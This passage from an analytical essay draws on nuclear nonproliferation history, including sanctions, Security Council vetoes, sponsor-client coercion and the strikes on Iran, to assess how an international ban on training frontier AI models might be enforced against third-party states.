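The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that most states prefer a world in which nobody new gets nuclear weapons, and will give them up if they expect others to do the same. In their account, the superpowers have to coerce the few states that want them anyway. The superpowers do this together, partly to share the burden and partly because each fears that the other would take advantage if it acted alone. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion, and say the superpowers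 can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

In their account, the superpowers learned the value of collusion from trouble with their own allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and took its forces out of NATO's command in 1966. China tested one in 1964. The Soviet Union had helped its nuclear programme, but by then the two governments were quarrelling bitterly. A client with its own bomb needs its sponsor less. The superpowers also cooperated against outsiders. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa into abandoning the site.

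The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that France and China were the main reason the superpowers changed course. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the Soviet Union worried most about a nuclear West Germany, and that the superpowers came together once each could destroy the other. If he is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, because Washington and Beijing do not yet feel that they could destroy each other with it.

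China's support for sanctions on North Korea also had limits. It resisted pressure that might bring down the government and send refugees across the border, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The UN Security Council capped North Korea's oil supply in 2017, but China would not agree to cut it off.

### The two vetoes

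The Security Council's unity over North Korea ended in May 2022, when Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after more missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the yearly renewal of the panel of experts that investigated breaches of the existing sanctions. The vote was 13 to 1, with China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years.

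Russia's representative called the sanctions "detached from reality" and objected that they had no end date. He accused the panel of relying on biased information and poor-quality photographs. China said the sanctions had raised tensions and hurt ordinary North Koreans, and should not last indefinitely. South Korea's representative compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The American representative said Russia cast it because the panel had started to report Russia's own violations.

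The American explanation fits the timing much better. The sanctions did lack an end date, but that was also true every year Russia voted to renew the panel. By 2024 Russia was firing North Korean shells and missiles at Ukraine, and that June it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea.

The second veto protected Iran. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the Iran panel of experts for a year. Eleven Council members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never begun work. The UN Secretary-General proposed members after the sanctions returned in 2025, but they never won approval, according to the Associated Press.

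Russia argued that the snapback was illegal and that the panel it restored therefore had no legal basis. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the subject (China Daily, *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN*, 2026). His deputy later told the General Assembly that the United States had left the deal and used force during negotiations, and that China had "no selfish interests" in the matter (China Daily, *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

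The American representative said the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia and China of choosing "to shield Iran", according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China's complaint about American conduct is partly fair, since the bombing of June 2025 began two days before a planned round of talks. Its claim to have no selfish interests is hard to accept because China is the main buyer of Iran's oil.

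Neither veto lifted any sanctions. The UN panel monitoring the North Korea sanctions closed on 30 April 2024, but states still have a legal duty to enforce the measures, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. Russia and China could stop the reporting but could not lift the sanctions on their own. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor the North Korea sanctions in October 2024, and France and others may do the same for Iran. Such teams can publish evidence, but they lack the UN's authority and the cooperation of China and Russia.

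A sponsor of a forbidden AI project could likewise continue to endorse the limit on training while objecting to the inspectors, disputing their procedures and delaying their appointment.

Russia's and China's interests had changed since they voted for the sanctions. The Quincy Institute says Russian cooperation began to falter when the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia needed weapons from both Iran and North Korea. China signed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran in 2021 and more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil from pre-2020 levels. Starting in 2018, it also called for sanctions relief for North Korea.

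### Which friends the United States stopped

The United States has shielded friends too. It settled for deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan that kept their nuclear arsenals hidden. Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries it instead coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes.

South Korea quickly gave in to American pressure over its mid-1970s plan to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Washington threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction there, and promised to keep its troops in the country, as Verdier (2008) recounts in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

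Taiwan took much longer. American officials confronted its leaders in 1976, 1977 and 1978, but Taiwan "tried hard to resist" and left them unsure whether it had really stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted the main demands in April 1977, including the closure of a research reactor. The next year, visiting American inspectors found signs of a secret enrichment programme (Carnegie Endowment (2007)). Taiwan did not end its weapons programme until 1988, after Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected to the United States (Cheung, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*). Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, yet it hid its work for a decade after promising to stop.

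Israel built its first bomb in 1967. Two years later President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one, and the United States stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, by the political scientist Or Rabinowitz, describes such American deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. According to a review of the book, Washington knowingly ignored all three programmes as long as the countries did not test.

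American treatment of Pakistan changed with how much Washington needed its help. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said America still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by the historian Hal Brands in Maddux). A $3.2 billion aid package followed in 1981. From 1985 American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, when Bush refused and the aid stopped. By then Pakistan already had what it needed to build a bomb, and it tested its bombs in 1998.

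Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, argue that the United States tried to prevent these three countries' programmes and, when that failed, worked to keep them from testing or displaying the weapons rather than simply giving up. In Maddux, the political scientist Julia Macdonald agrees that Washington did more than people often think. But she suspects it would have done more, perhaps by imposing heavier sanctions or withholding fighter jets from Israel, if these friendly countries had mattered less to it.

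A similar compromise would achieve much less with AI. An untested bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, and keeping it secret avoids provoking the neighbours. But the owner of a secret AI model could use it every day for weapons research or to build a better model, so a client's promise to keep its project quiet would do little to help an agreement prevent superintelligence.

### How much a single protector can do

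Bryan Early, a political scientist, examined nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He reports in Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014) that support from even one country that greatly increased its trade with the target made sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, and made the United States 7% more likely to give up.

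Suppose that sanctions had a 10% chance of succeeding each year and that a protector cut that chance by 30%, to 7%. Over ten years, the chance of success would fall from about 65% to 52%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one protector can do serious damage without making sanctions useless. Early also found that when a target's foreign aid rose by around $230 million, sanctions were about 9% less likely to succeed that year. Cuba relied on aid first from the Soviet Union and later from Venezuela.

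The countries that undermine American sanctions through trade are often America's friends. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early's study of 77 cases, found that the close allies of a country imposing sanctions were more likely than other states to undermine them through trade. Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all traded with Cuba, and the UAE helped Iran get around American sanctions for decades. Early's evidence favours the commercial explanation that companies go where sanctions have removed the competition.

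His cases mostly concern ordinary trade, in which many countries could replace the missing supplier. An AI project's protector would have to supply advanced chips or computing time on them, and few countries have much of either. If the United States, China and the countries that make chips all kept to an agreement, a third party would have far fewer possible protectors than Cuba had, but those that remained would be the governments enforcing the agreement.

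### Who sponsors the likely AI projects

The United States would have to restrain far more clients than China would.

| Third party | Relationship | American support | Chinese links |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American client, host and customer | Approval in November 2025 for G42 to buy up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips; military protection | A 2025 Emirati model uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base |
| Saudi Arabia | American client, host and customer | Approval for the same number of chips for Humain, a state-owned AI company; arms | Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's model in its own data centre |
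| South Korea | American treaty ally | Nvidia promised more than 260,000 chips in October 2025; about 28,500 troops | Naver, a leading internet company, used part of a Qwen model |
| France | American treaty ally with its own nuclear weapons | Nvidia chips | Few |
| Singapore | American security partner; customer of both | Nvidia chips and American cloud companies | Its national language-model project adopted Qwen as a base in November 2025 |
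| Malaysia | Host and customer of both | Nvidia chips and American cloud companies | Chinese companies rent computing there |
| Russia | Partner of China | Almost none | Electronics and other goods; the Kremlin ordered more joint work on AI in 2025 |

Most of these countries train on American chips, even when they start from a Chinese model. The Emirati model in the table, K2 Think, runs on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company. No single sponsor can stop such a project. Washington can block its next shipment of chips, but Beijing cannot recall the Qwen weights that Alibaba has published.

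Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence on Chinese models. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models from scratch, and in January 2026 it dropped one of them, Naver, after finding that Naver's entry relied on a component from Qwen. The same month, Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group whose members have promised to cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI.

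China has had fewer AI chips to offer than America. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei reportedly offered buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia only a few thousand chips that year, while Chinese companies wanted more than it could make. If Chinese production grows, Beijing could gain clients that depend on its chips as the UAE now depends on America's.

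A sponsor may also be reluctant to pressure its customers. Gibbons (2021) found little evidence that Russia and China ask the countries that buy their nuclear technology to accept the strictest inspections. Egypt arranged help with its El Dabaa nuclear plant while refusing an agreement that would give IAEA inspectors wider access. The United States and China might be equally lenient with buyers of AI chips unless they agreed on terms for both countries' exports.

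### When a client's data centre belongs to the sponsor

Some data centres in client states are effectively the sponsor's own computing power, located abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site on the Abu Dhabi campus. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. If OpenAI trained a forbidden model there, China would be unlikely to accept that the UAE was responsible. But if G42 trained one on its own chips in the next building, the UAE would be responsible, even though Washington had licensed the chips.

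A building's location is a poor way to decide who is responsible for it. Inspectors would need to know who owned the chips, who was using them, who held the model weights and who could shut the site down. These might be four different parties, and a new rental contract could change the user overnight. The MIRI plan's research ban extends abroad, so it would cover an American company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi. But a company could own the chips, rent them to a local partner and say it did not know what the partner was training.

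NATO's nuclear arrangements raised a similar question about control. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in West Germany and gave West German troops physical access to them, as Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50*. The weapons legally belonged to the United States, but a congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that American control over some weapons had become dangerously weak, according to Nuti's review in Maddux. The United States later put electronic locks on its weapons in Europe. American chips abroad would need similar locks, because a host government could seize the chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 35,000 of the chips approved for G42 could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about nine hours.

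American sites abroad also give China reason to suspect that the United States is using a client as a proxy. Washington could reduce that suspicion by counting these sites toward its own allowance and opening them to the same inspections. If it insisted they were Emirati, China could move its own companies' training to a friendly country and make the same argument.

### When a sponsor would enforce

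The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice a sponsor faces. A sponsor that shields a client's AI project makes a one-time gain, S, perhaps from the client's gratitude or a share in the results. It loses later, when the rival power stops restraining its own clients or itself. That restraint is worth L a year to the sponsor. The sponsor discounts future benefits by a factor of δ (delta) per year, so at δ = 0.9 it values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now.

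If the rival stops restraining itself next year and never starts again, the sponsor loses

δL + δ<sup>2</sup>L + δ<sup>3</sup>L + … = δL / (1 − δ)

The sponsor therefore enforces the agreement if S is no larger than δL / (1 − δ).

Suppose S is 10 and L is 2. At δ = 0.9, the rival's future restraint is worth 18, so the sponsor enforces. At δ = 0.8, it is worth only 8, and the sponsor shields its client. The break-even point is about 0.83, so a modest change in how much a government cares about the future can reverse its decision.

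Russia's change of policy fits this pattern. Russia gained more from shielding North Korea once it was receiving North Korean shells, and after 2022 it had little American goodwill left to lose. The United States made a similar choice over Pakistan in 1980, when the war in Afghanistan made Pakistan, an old client, much more valuable.

This calculation assumes that the rival notices within a year and never resumes its restraint. If the rival suspended its restraint for only three years, the loss at δ = 0.9 would be 4.9, and the sponsor would shield its client. A rival that could not tell whose project it had found might not respond at all.

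A decisive prize, such as lasting military supremacy, gives the sponsor much more reason to shield its client. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the client's project has a 1% chance of winning it for the sponsor. That raises S by 10, to 20, and the sponsor now shields the client even at δ = 0.9. The sponsor also values the rival's future restraint less if it thinks the agreement may soon end. With a 10% chance each year that somebody wins the prize and makes the agreement irrelevant, δ would fall from 0.9 to 0.81, and that restraint would be worth about 8.5 instead of 18.

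But the rival's restraint is worth more when the rival could also win the prize. If its unrestrained clients would have a 1% chance of winning it each year, L rises from 2 to 12. At δ = 0.9, ignoring the chance of an early end, that restraint is worth 108, far more than the sponsor's gain of 20. If the sponsor's own client has a 10% chance, however, S rises to 110 and the sponsor shields it again. The temptation to shield is greatest when a sponsor's client is close to success and the rival's clients are far behind. At present that would tempt Washington more often than Beijing, because most countries with many advanced chips are friends of the United States.

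The argument so far assumes that superintelligence would be a prize. A government that agreed with the MIRI researchers would expect a disaster instead. If shielding the project brought a 1% chance of a loss worth 1,000, the expected loss would cancel the gain of 10, and the sponsor would enforce even if it placed only a small value on the rival's restraint. Governments' beliefs about superintelligence could therefore matter more than their friendship with the client. Nuclear history is a weak guide here because an ally's bomb was inconvenient to its sponsor but seldom seemed to threaten the sponsor's survival.

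### What sponsors can do to their clients

Supporters of the sanctions plan can reasonably reply that a sponsor has much more to withhold from a client than from an enemy it stopped trading with long ago. Gary Hufbauer, an economist who has studied sanctions for decades, concludes that they work better against friends and worse against autocracies, according to a summary in Cato Unbound. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both friends and autocracies, so his findings support opposite predictions for them.

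The United States could refuse the Gulf states their next chip licence, withdraw the American engineers and companies that run their data centres, and stop supplying parts and software. It also sells them weapons and protects them from Iran. It could apply much of this pressure privately, without a vote at the UN, and a client could give in without public humiliation.

West Germany is evidence that such pressure can work. Gerzhoy studied its pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* and concluded that American protection alone was not enough to stop it. Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection, while assuring West Germany that it would continue if it complied. Gerzhoy expects such threats to work when the client depends heavily on its sponsor's armed forces.

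Other scholars put more weight on protection. Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue that a weak state with a reliable protector does not want the bomb, and that one without a protector has no opportunity to build it. Miller objects that West Germany had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States had ever given an ally, and still wanted nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy counts 12 of America's 27 clients as having explored or pursued them during the Cold War. A sponsor should therefore expect some clients to start forbidden AI projects even if it treats them well.

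Assuring a client may be harder than threatening it. Miller says Gerzhoy leaves unclear how many troops, or what kind of consultation, are enough to reassure a client. When President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, West Germany again became interested in its own bomb. An AI client might similarly want a say in how its sponsor used the most powerful permitted models. Assurance would be easier under a true halt because the sponsor would also be giving up frontier AI, whereas under the NPT West Germany was to forgo a weapon that the United States intended to keep.

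Clients can put pressure on their sponsors too. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that American chips need, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, owns stakes in OpenAI and other American AI companies. A client can also look for another sponsor. China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, so the United States was never the only outside influence on Pakistan's programme. American threats against the UAE would be much more effective if China joined an AI agreement and kept to it, because the UAE would have no comparable sponsor to turn to. They would be weaker if the two powers were competing for the UAE's business.

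France would be the hardest ally for the United States to stop. It has its own nuclear weapons, gets most of its electricity from its own reactors and can veto Security Council sanctions. The United States opposed an independent French bomb and refused to help France build one, but France tested one anyway. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration secretly began helping France improve its missiles.

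## How much delay and how much failure the rules can bear

After twenty years of UN sanctions, North Korea has about 60 warheads. Iran has no known bomb, but Israel and the United States have bombed it in two wars to keep it from getting one, and inspectors still cannot find its highly enriched uranium. How well sanctions did depends on which of their three aims we judge them by. To decide whether a similar record would be good enough for suppressing AI projects, we also need to know how much failure the world could survive.

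### What the sanctions achieved, aim by aim

Denying foreign supplies to North Korea at most slowed its nuclear weapons program. By 2006 the country had its own reactor, a plant for separating plutonium and enough plutonium for several bombs, so foreign suppliers had little left to withhold. It tested six bombs over the next eleven years. Denial had more effect on Iran, which took nineteen years to get from centrifuge designs to enriched uranium, though export controls explain only part of that delay.

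Coercion never made North Korea give up its weapons, but the later sanctions hurt the country. When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in return for relief from the main sanctions adopted since 2016. Trump refused, and the talks ended without a deal. If Trump had accepted, Kim would still have kept his warheads and any enrichment plants elsewhere.

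Coercion worked on Iran for a while. Under the 2015 deal, more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. But the countries imposing sanctions also compromised by letting Iran continue enrichment at a low level, which the Security Council had demanded in 2006 that it suspend. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal.

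An AI version of that compromise would let a third party train moderately large models under inspection, with a limit low enough to give the great powers some warning of anything more dangerous. Governments that mainly want time to react might settle for this. The MIRI researchers could accept it only if the limit was far below the dangerous level, and nobody knows where that level is.

Neither case is good evidence about deterrence, because both governments had already decided to go ahead when the sanctions began.

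### Governments that give in before sanctions start

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains that lists of sanctions contain so few successes because of a selection effect. A government that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions has no reason to wait, because it would then suffer the sanctions and still have to concede. It gives in early, often privately, and never appears on the list. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on governments that doubted the threat or had decided they could bear the sanctions.

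Drezner tested the idea on 195 cases in which the United States threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour rights or environmental rules. American law requires officials to make such threats openly, so there is a record even of threats that were never carried out. In 69% of the cases the United States never imposed the sanctions. Two-thirds of those targets made significant concessions, compared with 42% of the targets that it did sanction. The gap was widest in labour disputes, where threats alone succeeded in 15 of 26 cases and sanctions, once imposed, succeeded in none of seven.

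A government might change its fishing rules to keep an export market and still refuse to give up a weapon it thinks it needs to survive. Drezner answers that higher stakes would lower the overall success rate but not change when the successes happen. He also mentions that governments may not threaten targets they expect to resist, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had deterred governments from starting new ones. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's later book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), reports that sanctions succeeded against programmes already under way in three of 22 cases, or about 14%. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions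 by that rate to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write, while ignoring everyone who slowed down.

The visible record can greatly understate the effect of sanctions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen lose interest for their own reasons, and the threat of sanctions stops another fifteen that would have gone ahead. Ten start anyway, and sanctions stop one of them. The visible success rate is 10%. But sanctions or the threat of them stopped 16 of the 25 governments that would otherwise have gone ahead, or 64%. In a real case, the two groups of fifteen would be hard to tell apart, because neither left a weapons programme to study.

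Miller tries to separate them by looking at how much each country depended on the United States for trade, aid and troops. If sanctions deter, dependent countries should have become less likely to start programmes once American threats became believable in the late 1970s, and he finds that they did. The reviewers are mostly persuaded, but Julia Macdonald points out that suppliers were tightening nuclear export controls in the same years. Fuhrmann wonders whether the NPT partly explains the change, although Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership.

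If Miller is right, Iran and North Korea are about the worst pair of countries for judging deterrence. Neither depended much on the United States, so both had less to fear from its threats than South Korea or Taiwan did. Fuhrmann reads Miller as suggesting that Iran may have yielded in 2015 because it had expected American penalties and then faced penalties from most of the world. Most of the countries that could run a frontier AI project today depend on the United States far more than Iran did.

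### Whether anyone has made such a threat about AI

A threat of sanctions should deter a government that believes the threat, expects the sanctions to cost more than the project is worth, and trusts that it can avoid them by holding back. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) sets out these conditions and calls the last one crucial and often overlooked. Even very costly sanctions give a government little reason to change if it concludes that nothing it does will satisfy those imposing them.

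The first condition is missing for AI. American threats to sanction countries over their nuclear programs became believable after Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or plutonium-separation technology. Presidents could waive the penalties, but only openly. No comparable law punishes a country for training too large a model.

The second condition could hold for a country like the UAE, which would lose its chips, its American partners and perhaps its military protection. It would not hold for any government convinced that superintelligence would make it supreme, since no loss of trade could outweigh supremacy.

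Current chip controls fail the third condition because they depend on who the buyer is. A Chinese company cannot escape the American rule of November 2026 by training smaller models, so the rule may slow the company down but gives it no reason to hold back. G42's agreement to drop Chinese suppliers was closer to what deterrence requires, because the company was able to drop them and got American chips in return.

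Threats of sanctions may still deter developers in many countries who are already training large models, because they started before anyone threatened them. In Miller's account, sanctions worked on South Korea and Taiwan partly because both had begun their nuclear programmes before American threats were believable. Unlike North Korea, they had not weighed the penalty and accepted it, and neither have Mistral and G42. If the United States and China made a serious threat now, it would be new information to nearly every AI developer outside their borders.

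### How long sanctions take

| Target | Pressure began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | First UN sanctions, 2006 | No disarmament by December 2026 | Over 20 years so far |
| Taiwan | American demands, 1976 | Weapons programme ended, 1988 | About 12 years |
| Iran | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | Nuclear deal, July 2015 | 8½ years |
| Iran | European oil embargo in force, July 2012 | Interim deal, November 2013 | 17 months |
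| South Korea | American pressure, 1975 | Plutonium plant cancelled, early 1976 | About a year |
| ZTE, a company | Ban on American supplies, April 2018 | Main operations ceased | One month |

The two rows for Iran measure different things. Early UN sanctions were mild, and Iran began serious bargaining only after it had lost much of its oil income. In June 2013 it had also elected a president who campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, so the embargo was not the only cause. Still, a coalition that started with its heaviest measures might need only a year or two to bring a country to serious bargaining.

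The eight and a half years between Iran's first UN sanctions and its nuclear deal is a long time by the standards of AI in 2026. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, which would mean 17 models in that time. MIRI estimates that a joint American and Chinese pause with no enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. If coercion takes eight and a half years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any month, it has about a 21% chance of working within two years and a 6% chance within six months. These figures overstate its chances, because the average leaves out North Korea.

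Denial acts sooner, and a rough calculation shows how much time it might buy. Take a model that would need 100 days of training on a full set of chips. An embargo leaves the project with too few by a factor of k, so it would take k times as long. But the project can also wait for better methods to reduce the computing it needs. If that need halves every h months and training starts after t months, the finish comes at

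t + k × D × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

where D is the original 100 days, or about 3.3 months. An owner who chose the best moment to start would finish this much later than with a full set of chips:

| Chips available | Need halves every 8 months | Need halves every 80 months |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the full set | 20 months | 30 months |
| One hundredth | Nearly 4 years | About 19 years |

The eight-month column uses the recent pace of research, and the other column assumes that a halt slows research to a tenth of that pace. The table doesn't account for chip breakdowns, and it assumes that the owner can use every new method as it appears. With a tenth of the chips, the delay is about two years either way, roughly as long as the oil embargo took to bring Iran to an interim deal. A coalition that could hold an outsider to a hundredth of the chips and also slow research would have time for almost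 any kind of diplomacy.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing. Its plan also provides for inspecting suspect sites in member countries within 24 hours. The Security Council, by contrast, imposed its first sanctions on Iran about fifteen months after the IAEA's finding against the country in September 2005. It sanctioned North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test, but that kind of evidence comes too late.

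### The strikes on Iran

Governments that think sanctions are too slow have used force before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then secretly began a larger programme to enrich uranium. Stuxnet probably destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Both attacks caused some delay, but neither ended the programme it targeted.

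The campaign against Iran since June 2025 has been far heavier. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments suggested a setback of perhaps only months.

Later American estimates were similar. Before the strikes, intelligence agencies thought Iran could make bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, according to Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. So destroying all three enrichment plants known to be operating added roughly half a year.

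Two months of the second war, which began on 28 February 2026, did not change the estimate. American forces had mostly attacked Iran's leaders, conventional weapons and arms factories. Israel hit nuclear sites, but few important ones remained that bombs could reach. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the nuclear programme, told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that Iran's nuclear material was probably in sites too deep for American munitions to reach.

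The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group run by the former UN inspector David Albright, disagrees with the agencies. In May it concluded from satellite images that the strikes had destroyed at least six sites connected with building a weapon, and that Iran had lost equipment and specialists that would be hard to replace. It rates Iran's chance of completing a bomb as low, even over one to two years, as Vilches Arguello (2026) reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*.

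The two assessments may differ partly because the agencies estimated how long Iran would need if its effort went reasonably well, while the institute gave more weight to the chance that the effort would fail. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and nobody outside the country knows how well their successors could do the work.

Iran has also not visibly tried to recover. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Those sixteen months are already longer than the agencies' estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The war, the blockade and fear of another attack may explain the inactivity. Iran may also be working at sites hidden from satellites.

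Inspectors can't settle the question. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Some of the remaining sites are also harder to attack. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) describes one that is buried and reports that a Pentagon agency is hurrying to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the bombs used in 2025.

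Force may also have made Iran want a bomb more. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, argues in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that the war set back Iran's nuclear abilities but may have ruined the chance of an effective deal for years. He expects the war to leave a weaker government that is more determined to build a weapon. We can't yet test this prediction, because the government would keep quiet whether it was determined to build a weapon or too frightened to try.

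The Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November 2026. Iran responded by choking off the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. Governments considering the same policy for AI would have to expect that a target might retaliate in ways unrelated to its data centres.

### What bombing a data centre would leave behind

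A data centre is a much easier target than Fordow. It usually stands above ground and depends on cooling equipment and power lines that are easy to damage. Iran can eventually make new centrifuges, but a small third party could not make new AI chips. If the embargo held, destroying the chips could set its project back by years, much longer than the American estimate of Iran's delay.

The timing of an attack would matter more than it did in Iran, where the enriched uranium survived. The AI equivalent of that uranium is the file of model weights, which may have copies in several countries. An attack during training could destroy the chips and, with luck, the unfinished model. An attack after training would only limit how many copies of the model the owner could run.

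That pushes the attackers to act early, when they know least about what the project would produce. Israel and the United States could at least point to uranium enriched to 60%, for which Iran had no convincing civilian use. A coalition attacking a half-finished training run would have only a chip count and perhaps an informant as evidence.

Countries have also tended not to attack those that can retaliate severely. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but decided to negotiate, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. No country has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it got the bomb. A coalition trying to suppress AI projects could threaten air strikes against the UAE much more credibly than against Russia, France or Pakistan.

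The MIRI Technical Governance Team also recognises that a state may rush to finish if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other countries that have their own chips may leave the agreement and join the race if they doubt that sabotage will work, so a failed attack could cause the race it was meant to prevent.

### Where the danger begins

Everyone agrees on roughly what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, so governments could describe Iran's progress as a length of time and argue about whether a few months' warning was enough. Having that measure did not make them act quickly. Iran exceeded the deal's enrichment limit in July 2019, then reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, but UN sanctions did not return until more than six years after it first exceeded the limit.

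An AI project could advance by similar steps, and nobody would know how many were left. MIRI set its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations as a safety margin because its researchers don't know where the danger starts. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 66 times as many operations, and GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe. A third party that trained a model slightly above the limit could accurately say that people everywhere had used more powerful models for years. Its allies would consider that a good reason to oppose sanctions, and even more so an air strike.

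The MIRI researchers would answer that methods keep improving, so the same number of operations may produce something more dangerous next year. Their plan therefore lets the agreement's technical body change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, for 30 days unless the governing council objects. This is a sensible protection against surprises, but deterrence depends on a government knowing what it must avoid, and a country that never joined would have no say in changes to the limit.

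Any limit will be either too high or too low. If it is too high, the first project to reach superintelligence might do so without ever breaking the rule. If it is too low, the coalition will use up money and goodwill on harmless projects, and may have less support when it meets a dangerous one. Negotiators face the problems of a low limit every day but would see a high limit fail only once, so they will probably be under steady pressure to raise it.

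### Nine nuclear states and one superintelligence

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries would have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them in 2026. By that standard the effort to limit their spread has gone well, even though it failed to stop India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. A tenth nuclear state would be dangerous, but other countries' weapons would restrain it, as they have restrained the first nine.

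The MIRI researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so by their reasoning the coalition would have to stop every forbidden project. If it stops each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all n projects is p<sup>n</sup>.

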